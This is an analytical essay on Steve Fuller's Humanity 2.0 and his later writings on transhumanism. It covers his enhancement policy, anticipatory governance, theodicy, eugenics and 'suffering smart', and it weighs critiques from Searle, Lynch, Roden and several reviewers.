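In the second half of the 2012 article, which is about welfare policy, Fuller claims that the standard by which a just liberal society measures our humanity is shifting from the "potential" to the "virtual". A being's potential is what it can become from its starting point, as an acorn can become an oak. The virtual, as he uses the word in 2009, is a form that can be realised in more than one way, including nature's. He compares natural and synthetic fibres, which differ in how they are produced and what they can do but are equally real, and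 the synthetic one may be better.

Hearing can illustrate what this would mean for a health service. Under the standard of potential, a doctor asks whether a patient hears as well as her ears could with proper care. Under the virtual standard, the doctor asks whether she hears as well as anyone could with the best device available, whatever it is made of. Good care can meet the first standard, but the second rises whenever a better device appears, so even a patient with healthy ears might have a claim on the health service.

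A government could accept that the virtual standard is coming and still pay only to treat illness, leaving enhancement to private buyers. But when some people buy enhancements, that can change what other people need.

### Falling behind without getting worse

Fuller takes the phrase "always already disabled" from debates about "ableism", which he uses to mean promoting abilities without limit, regardless of the species or material that has them. He credits the disability scholar Gregor Wolbring as the leading analyst of ableism. People in an ableist society would always be close to falling behind, because others would expect them to upgrade themselves regularly.

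Suppose a woman scores 100 on a memory test, which is the median, so she does better than half the population. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. A new drug then adds 20 points to everyone else's score, raising the median to 120. Her memory hasn't changed, but she now does better than only about 9 people in 100. If she takes the drug and also gains 20 points, she returns to the median. She remembers more than she used to, but she has gained no advantage over anyone, and a better drug could raise the median to 140.

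In the 2014 dialogue, Fuller names two serious problems with the ableist ideal. One is what economists call positional goods, whose value to the owner depends on other people not having them. The other is that people have no reasonable way to opt out of a "normal" that keeps rising. He imagines someone late in this century being asked why she has not taken the latest drug, and he thinks wanting to stay normal will not be an adequate answer.

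How much the woman loses depends on how people use the test. If anyone who scores 90 can do a job safely, she is as fit for it as before, and she suffers only if the employer insists on hiring from the top half. A government could therefore protect her by forbidding employers to demand more than the work requires. Fuller doubts that such limits would hold. He expects governments to regulate performance drugs in sport and education considerably, but not to stop their advance.

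Fuller concludes that both problems are part of the human condition, since we are dissatisfied by nature. That may be true, but it is a poor defence of a policy that would make the dissatisfaction worse. People have always been able to envy a neighbour's memory, but they have not had to take a drug to keep their jobs. Fuller also leaves open whether the change would help people who are disabled in the ordinary sense or marginalise them further.

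### Paying for enhancement

Fuller would address unequal access through public provision. In VICE's *Talking To The Future Humans*, he says the government should track who takes up new enhancements. Once lacking an enhancement seriously disadvantages people, for instance in getting or keeping a job, he thinks Britain's National Health Service should supply it, as it does hearing aids. In 2009 he had preferred a stricter arrangement, in which welfare systems would adopt enhancements quickly, monitor the effects of mass use and restrict access elsewhere.

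If the health service waits to provide the drug until the norm has changed, the first buyers will already have the better jobs, but if it provides the drug early, the state itself changes the norm. Either way, providing it helps the woman in the example only if she wanted the drug and could not afford it.

Fuller has a good reason for not leaving enhancement to drug companies. As he explained to Savirimuthu, a company depends on sales, whereas a state still collects taxes when a public project fails, so it can afford more failures. He also distinguishes "open access" from "public access". Open access lets anyone use a resource, which in practice favours the already powerful. Under public access, the state owns the resource, licenses its use and handicaps the strongest users.

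*Who Should Govern the Welfare State 2.0?*, an academic comment on Fuller, describes the resulting model as using taxation to spread the benefits of risky experiments through society. The model is set in a future where some people have enhanced themselves and others are trapped in Humanity 1.0, unable to get expensive treatments. Taxation can spread the profits from a memory drug but not the improved memory itself, so the state would have to buy the drug for everyone at a time when it was supposed to be saving money.

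The risks of enhancement are harder to share than the benefits. Fuller expects "major failures along the way" and wants states to provide a safety net or insurance for people who undergo enhancement. He says there will probably never be a clear answer to when an enhancement is safe enough for general use. Insurance can support someone injured by a treatment, but it can't undo the injury, and an insurer would need some idea of how often injuries happen. Fuller later developed this side of the policy with Veronika Lipinska in *The Proactionary Imperative*.

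### Debate as preparation

The policy also needs public willingness, which Fuller discusses under the name "anticipatory governance". This means drawing up rules for a technology, and studying how the public will receive it, before the technology exists. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz led the largest American effort of this kind, at Arizona State University. As a precedent, Fuller cites a papal bull of 1317 that banned turning base metals into gold, although nobody was close to doing it.

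In the modern version, social scientists present imagined futures to people in "science cafés" and online, after scientists have checked that the scenarios are plausible. Fuller writes that, "intentionally or not", this gets citizens used to the changes that may be coming. He compares it to what he says social psychologists call "inoculation": people who have spent time discussing an extreme threat will more readily accept a milder one. (The term usually means something close to the opposite. In the standard experiments, people who meet a weak argument against their beliefs become better at resisting a strong one.)

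Rick Searle, who writes the blog Utopia or Dystopia, quotes these remarks from pages 147 and 148 of the book. In his post *The Terrifying Banality of Humanity 2.0* (2013), he accuses Fuller of "politics as deception". As Searle reads him, Fuller values public debate only as a public relations campaign, in which extreme proposals win people over to transhumanism. Searle adds that on page 150 Fuller compares this indirect method to the way socialism succeeded as a means of staving off communism.

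On this passage, Searle has mistaken a description for a proposal. In the nearly identical passage in the 2009 article, Fuller is describing what social scientists do, and he remarks that their work looks more like public relations or marketing than ethics. He also warns that the scenarios lower people's guard against possible harms, and that the public may turn against science if the promised benefits do not arrive. He would be unlikely to point out these problems if he were recommending a trick.

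Fuller's comparison of transhumanism with socialism is harder to excuse. He made it in 2009 while discussing the bioethicist John Harris, who defends enhancement without openly calling himself a transhumanist. Fuller wrote that transhumanism, like socialism, is still politically incorrect enough to require "(at least verbally) indirect means". He may only be explaining Harris's caution, but "require" sounds like advice to anyone who shares the goal. Jones, a much less hostile reader than Searle, also took anticipatory governance to be the regime Fuller favours. If Fuller does favour it, knowing that it works partly as marketing, he should explain how to keep the marketing out.

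In 2014 Fuller told the students that people were already getting used to merging with computers, less through explicit instruction than through a "propaganda stream" of news stories, films and video games, and he did not seem troubled by it. But in the same exchange he called autonomy a basic condition of humanity, so that "the people themselves need to say yes". He would insist on a vote even if people used it to choose Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. This position rules out imposing enhancement on an unwilling public, but it still allows preparing the public until it is willing, which is what Searle fears.

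### Jones and BioCentre on the blueprint

Fuller called the chapter a policy blueprint, but two reviewers who liked it disagreed. Jones found it "more a check-list than a roadmap" and finished it unsure what the next steps were. The reviewer for BioCentre thought it was perhaps the most helpful chapter in the book but was disappointed by its title, because the chapter gave no precise plan for developing policy.

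Jones valued the chapter's practical questions, such as how to involve users early, as software developers do, and whether a nanotechnology treatment should follow the standards of medicine or of nanotechnology. He also took seriously its argument that sociologists, because of their discipline's connection with the welfare state, might defend ordinary people's interests in a field dominated by private money. He wished that Fuller had written more on such questions and less on theology. BioCentre's reviewer thought that the chapter could inform good policy later, and welcomed the role it gave sociologists in bringing the disciplines together.

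Their complaint is fair. Fuller titled the last part of the 2009 article "Very General Policy Recommendations" and admitted that it would do "for purposes of meeting a deadline". A health minister who wanted to follow his recommendations would still need to know how large a disadvantage must be before the state pays for an enhancement, and who measures the disadvantage.

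## Eugenics, suffering, and the verdicts of transhumanists and other readers

Fuller expects enhancement to hurt some people, and in the last chapter he tries to explain how that could be acceptable. He starts from Scotus. If enhancement makes human powers more like God's, people who redesign human beings take over part of God's role, and they also face the old complaint that he allows evil. When an experimental gene therapy kills a volunteer, for example, her family will want an explanation from its designers. A theodicy is an attempt to explain how evil can exist in a world made by a good God. The best-known one comes from the German philosopher Leibniz, who argued that this is the best of all possible worlds and that its evils would look necessary to anyone who could see the whole.

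In the abstract of his chapter *In Search of Humanity 2.0's Moral Horizon*, Fuller (2011) calls suffering the traditional barrier to understanding God's ways. Welfare states and socialist regimes tried to lower this barrier, and so perhaps to complete creation, by relieving suffering collectively. He says this strategy recycles evil as good, under an "end justifies the means" ethic that spreads both benefits and harms more evenly and gives people a sense of shared fate. In wartime rationing, for example, everyone goes a little short and nobody starves. Fuller finds a similar attitude in the biblical prophets, who praised perseverance, and in Malthus, a clergyman. On Fuller's reading, Malthus saw all living things as rough drafts of some higher being that God struggles to shape out of stubborn matter.

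Lynch (2016), in *Social Epistemology Transformed*, a critical essay on one of Fuller's later books, points out that Fuller gives two different explanations of suffering. Either it serves God's larger plan, or God cannot fully control his material. Neither helps a human designer much. The first depends on God knowing how everything will turn out, which no scientist knows. The second fits engineers, but repeated failures usually give an engineer a reason to slow down.

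### How to suffer smart

"Suffering smart" is Fuller's phrase for making good use of unavoidable suffering. His readers disagree about what it requires. The reviewer for Progress Educational Trust took it to mean causing pain to as few people as possible, but the abstract describes sharing harms more equally. These rules can conflict. Under the first, researchers would test a drug by making ten people very ill rather than by giving a thousand people a mild fever, while the second would require the opposite choice. Searle read the phrase as a euphemism for dismantling the protections of research subjects, so that individuals would sacrifice their health or their lives for the honour of speeding up science.

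Remedios connects suffering smart with what Fuller calls moral entrepreneurship, in which someone who has done evil decides to recycle it into good. The idea is that such a person owes society a debt and has learned how to act on a large scale. Fuller's examples are the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the financier George Soros and Robert McNamara.

McNamara was US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s and sent more than half a million soldiers to South Vietnam. According to the American Philosophical Society's *Robert S. McNamara* (2017), he left office on 1 March 1968, became president of the World Bank a month later and stayed until 1981. There he lent money to poor countries to reduce poverty. Remedios objects that the lending also did damage, because many countries could not repay their loans and some of the borrowing governments were corrupt. The Nation's *McNamara* is much harsher, rejecting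 his claim to moral redemption and arguing that he made his own decisions at the bank, with no president or general to share the blame.

Even if the loans had all succeeded, it's hard to see what the war contributed to them. McNamara had already run the Ford Motor Company, and another able executive could have taken the job without having helped run a war. Guilt may have made him work harder, but the people his loans helped were mostly not the people his bombs had hurt, and a good loan in one country could not make up for harm in another. Admiring such careers is also dangerous, because an official who expects to make amends later has less reason to avoid doing harm now. Fuller could make the more modest claim that people who have done great harm should spend the rest of their lives doing good, and that we should let them, which is sensible but doesn't make the harm good.

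### Pages 142, 244 and 228

Searle's moral case against the book rests largely on three short passages. In each, readers have to work out whether Fuller is predicting, describing or recommending something.

The first is about eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits, historically often by coercion. On page 142, as quoted by Searle, Fuller says that eugenics matters to the project of enhancement because its history establishes that "one is to regard" people "not as ends in themselves" but as a means of producing benefits. This accurately describes how eugenicists thought, but "is to regard" sounds like an instruction, and Fuller says the viewpoint is relevant to a project he supports. Searle's quotation breaks off at the word "benefits", so it doesn't show whether Fuller went on to warn enhancers about their project's roots in eugenics, which would make the sentence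 a criticism, or to build on the idea, which would make it a recommendation.

His later writing makes the recommendation more likely. In *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference* (Fuller, 2016), his reply to Lynch, he suggests that citizens who already ask which policies would benefit society might also ask what sort of people they want in it. A couple thinking about another child would consider whether its birth was likely to benefit everyone, and refrain if it was not. Fuller says that Nazi atrocities and welfare-state eugenicists' crude notions of ability and disability cloud our judgement of this idea. He still calls it "the direction of normative travel" and thinks it leads somewhere better. He stresses that the original eugenicists wanted people to decide for themselves. Many governments instead sterilised people by force.

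The passage on page 244 is mainly a prediction. Fuller says that we "must envisage the prospect" of a change in the moral image of Nazi Germany, like the one the American sociologist Barrington Moore described for the French Revolution. Moore had argued that the revolution's violence helped make later democracy possible. Fuller adds that there have been only "the barest hints" of Nazi rehabilitation, "helped along by the deaths" of people who remembered Nazism. Searle asks whether those deaths make us wiser in Fuller's eyes. In the quoted words, Fuller claims only that rehabilitation becomes easier when the witnesses are gone, which is a plausible claim about memory. He doesn't say there whether he would welcome it, and Searle leaves out some of the text between the two halves of the passage.

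The comparison with France is weak even on Fuller's own terms. Later generations could separate the French Revolution's ideals from the guillotine because the revolution had proclaimed rights they wanted to keep. In Utopia or Dystopia's *Was Nazi Evil Unique?*, Searle draws on the historian Timothy Snyder to argue that Hitler hated every universal ideal and wanted people to submit to the endless racial struggle he thought nature required. Fuller defines humanity as organised resistance to natural selection. If Snyder is right, Nazism attacked humanity as Fuller defines it, and left no ideal that later generations could separate from its crimes.

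On page 228 Fuller suggests that with technologies inspired by nature "we might think more imaginatively (aka divinely)" about securing the greatest good for the greatest number, especially how "parts of individuals" might come under that heading. Searle connects this with Utilitaria, a country invented by the political theorist Steven Lukes, where society cares for people until old age and then takes them apart to supply the young. He thinks Fuller has turned Lukes's satire into a prescription. But the quoted sentence recommends only a way of thinking, and on its own it doesn't show what Fuller meant by "parts". The word could mean organs taken from the old, kidneys that living donors give willingly, or cells and genetic data.

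### The individual as a means

Searle concludes that the individual is a "non-entity" for Fuller, a bridge to some future intelligence. On this view, the longer life that most transhumanists want for themselves has no point. Searle finds the same collectivism on page 205, where Fuller says that the invention of the corporation set the path to the "noosphere", Teilhard's word for a layer of mind surrounding the earth. Searle also rejects theodicy as a model for ethics. He argues that science may look at the world from above, but that anything can be justified from there, and people have to make moral decisions from within it.

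Everyone uses other people as means, as a patient uses a surgeon, but Kant objected only to using someone *merely* as a means. Consent is the usual way to tell the difference. Fuller said in 2014 that the people must say yes to enhancement, so it is too strong to claim that individuals count for nothing with him. But a majority can approve a policy that injures someone who voted against it, and that person has little basis for objecting under a theory that values people for the benefits they produce.

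Libertarian transhumanists avoid this problem by starting from the individual. Their central principle is morphological freedom, which Alexander Thomas's 2024 book *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* defines as each person's right to modify their body or to reject modification. Fuller explains it as an extension of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's view that we are free to do whatever we want if we leave others equally free. Transhumanists add that we are free to be whoever we want. On this view, a person's refusal of an implant is final, however useful her participation would have been. But Thomas points out that people who choose for themselves can also be blamed when the choice goes badly.

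Searle addresses a different group, the technoprogressives, who believe that technology can improve human life if it is safe and fairly distributed. This definition comes from *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist leanings. Searle argues that the movement must "divorce and divest itself" from its transhumanist roots, and from the religious hopes he detects in them, to stay ethically viable. Fuller meets the IEET's condition of fair distribution, since he wants the state to supply enhancements to people who cannot afford them, but he fails the safety condition because he would go ahead before anyone knew that the enhancements were safe. Technoprogressives therefore have good reason to reject his view of risk, but Searle needs more than one writer's book to show that they should abandon transhumanism.

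### Fuller's reply to Lynch

Lynch objects to theodicy in the most general terms. He says that if total knowledge will one day justify every sacrifice, the theory can excuse any amount of suffering. He compares Fuller to a Leninist who breaks eggs now for an omelette later, and predicts that many people will suffer failed treatments so that a few can reach Humanity 2.0.

In his reply, Fuller accepts much of this description. He grants that the God of theodicy may be rational and efficient but "not very compassionate", and he thinks Darwin turned away from such a God partly out of grief for his daughter. He then questions the value of compassion. In the Calvinist tradition he draws on, compassion is good only when it is useful, and it does harm if it makes people feel safe when they are in danger. A sufferer should come to understand that her plight serves a higher purpose.

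In his positive argument, Fuller treats evil as error. We can try to prevent an error, or we can let it happen and use it, and he says learning normally involves using one error and then preventing the next. He applies this to humanity as a whole, so that progress becomes a bold hypothesis that we test by taking ever greater risks. The longer we beat the odds, he writes, the more likely it is that "we know what we're doing".

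That is true, but survival is weaker evidence than he needs. Suppose a reckless society has a 5 per cent chance of ruin each time it takes a great risk, and a wise one has a 1 per cent chance. After ten risks, the reckless society has about a 60 per cent chance of having survived and the wise one about 90 per cent. Someone who began by thinking her society was equally likely to be either kind should, after it survives ten risks, put the chance that it is the wise one at only about 60 per cent.

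The argument also fails to distinguish the person who suffers from an error from the people who learn from it. Fuller sees this difficulty at the end of his reply, where he asks who benefits when someone's vulnerability is exposed. He says that if someone else benefits, they can exploit the victim, as a Mafia boss or an employer might. A drug company that learns from a volunteer's injury is in that position.

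The philosopher John Danaher discussed these questions with Fuller in 2017 on Danaher's podcast, Philosophical Disquisitions. They talked about whether transhumanism offers freedom from suffering or a freedom to suffer, about risk, consent and compensation, and then about whether eugenics could or should be rehabilitated. A volunteer who understands the danger can reasonably claim a freedom to suffer, but that freedom does not cover a child whose parents had her genes altered, because she did not consent and paying her afterwards would not change that.

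### *The Proactionary Imperative*

Fuller and Veronika Lipinska turned the closing chapter's ethics into a political programme in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They expect the division between left and right to give way to one between precautionary ("down") and proactionary ("up") politics. They think morphological freedom alone cannot mobilise a population, so they look for a model in the progressive side of early eugenics. Their version, "hegenetics", would treat genetic inheritance as the collective property of groups, who would benefit when others studied or used their genes. They also want society to encourage medical self-experiment and to honour people harmed by it, much as it honours soldiers.

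In his review on Utopia or Dystopia, Searle found the book "by far the most articulate and morally anchored" of Fuller's works that he had read, but thought it ignored the record of medical experiments outside Nazi Germany. He says Fuller and Lipinska assume that looser rules would bring faster cures but never show it. If they were right, he argues, the Soviet Union or China should have been among the most medically advanced countries in the world. That comparison proves little, because those countries differed from the West in wealth and much else, but Searle is right that the burden of proof lies with the people who want to remove the protections. The comparison with soldiers should also worry volunteers, because a soldier cannot leave in the middle of a battle, whereas a research subject can normally withdraw from a trial at any time.

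Searle also objects to the genetics. Citing the technologist Ramez Naam, who favours enhancement, he points out that thousands of genes influence traits such as intelligence, so changing any one would achieve little and changing many could have unwanted effects. Naam expects parents to accept such risks only to prevent serious disease. Searle also finds it odd that Fuller writes so little about protecting children in a book about eugenics, and he can't see how shared ownership of genes would apply to an electronic implant.

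In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Thomas calls it "spurious and simplistic" to suppose that "up" versus "down" is the only question in future politics. Divisions among transhumanists support his point, since libertarians and technoprogressives both want enhancement but disagree about who should pay for it. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* criticises the "up" position as a view from nowhere, an objection close to Searle's complaint about judging human life from above.

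### Zombies and an affiliate scholar

Fuller tested the patience of other transhumanists with an essay for the IEET, *We May Look Crazy to Them, But They Look Like Zombies* (Fuller, 2015). He supposes that transhumanists are right about the future and asks how they should regard people who don't believe them. He writes that those who accept a natural lifespan of under a hundred years are "programmed for destruction" by their own ideas, and so look like zombies to a transhumanist. He considers killing the zombies, avoiding them or bringing them fully to life, and settles on persuasion, as BioEdge reported with some relief.

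The philosopher David Roden, writing as turingcop, answered that essay in *Politics as Zombie Warfare*. Transhumanism, he argues, extends humanism, so it inherits humanism's commitment to public reason. People who argue in good faith must treat their opponents as able to be persuaded and be ready to change their own minds. Calling opponents zombies breaks that commitment, even if one still talks to them. Roden also objects on the basis of his own view that we cannot know in advance what future agents will be like. A being with no sense of itself as lasting through time might not care about living longer, so there may be no single correct attitude to long life.

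The zombies are plainly a provocation, but Roden's first point holds. Fuller wants the people to consent to enhancement, and their consent can't mean much if refusing only shows that they are zombies. Fuller compares winning their consent to the work of aid workers who try to persuade a poor society to accept changes that would double life expectancy from 40 to 80. He admits that development aid has a "chequered history", which includes the World Bank under McNamara. Searle answered Fuller's essays of this period in *Stalinism as Transhumanism*, published on Utopia or Dystopia, which uses the Soviet Union under Stalin to consider whether transhumanist movements should rely on a revolutionary state or on violence.

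None of this made Fuller an outcast among transhumanists. The Kurzweil Library had listed *Humanity 2.0* among its "good books" in 2013. In 2015 IEET appointed him an affiliate scholar along with three of its other writers, and IEET (2017) still described him as one. The appointment shows that organised transhumanists considered him worth hearing, but not that they shared his theology or his views on eugenics.

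### A milestone that is hard going

Remedios gives the book its highest praise, calling it a "milestone" in Fuller's work. Social epistemology had dealt with how societies organise knowledge, and *Humanity 2.0* adds the question of what happens when the knower can change too, through enhancement or through an avatar. Remedios was on the editorial board of the journal Fuller founded, so he was a friendly judge, but Fuller's later career supports his judgment. *Knowing Humanity in the Social World*, which Remedios wrote with Dusek in 2018, is largely about the work that followed from this change. Its publisher says that this later work drew at least as much criticism as Fuller's earlier work.

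BioCentre's reviewer found the ideas "cogent" and thought that even readers who strongly disagreed would come away with clearer views of their own. The reviewer also said the book raised the debate by a level, "if not several levels". Palgrave quotes that remark in its publicity but omits the first half of the sentence, where the reviewer says some of the material is heavy and could be simpler.

Many readers agreed that the book was heavy. Jones, in Communicate Science, called it "hard going" for anyone not used to sociology and recommended watching Fuller's six short videos about it first. The scientist who reviewed it for Progress Educational Trust said that some of the arguments went over her head, and Gunnarsdóttir did not find it an easy read either. But the philosopher Stephen Turner calls it "accessible" in an endorsement on Palgrave's page. The book still reached a general audience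 through reviews by Julian Baggini in the *Financial Times* and Steven Poole in the *Guardian*. Baggini also discussed it with Fuller at a Bristol bookshop, in the podcast *Humanity 2.0*.

The book's dense style is a bigger problem than it would be in most academic books because it affects the moral argument. Fuller moves between reporting other people's views and offering his own without always marking the change. He could have avoided some of Searle's anger by saying plainly which he was doing, especially on a subject like eugenics.
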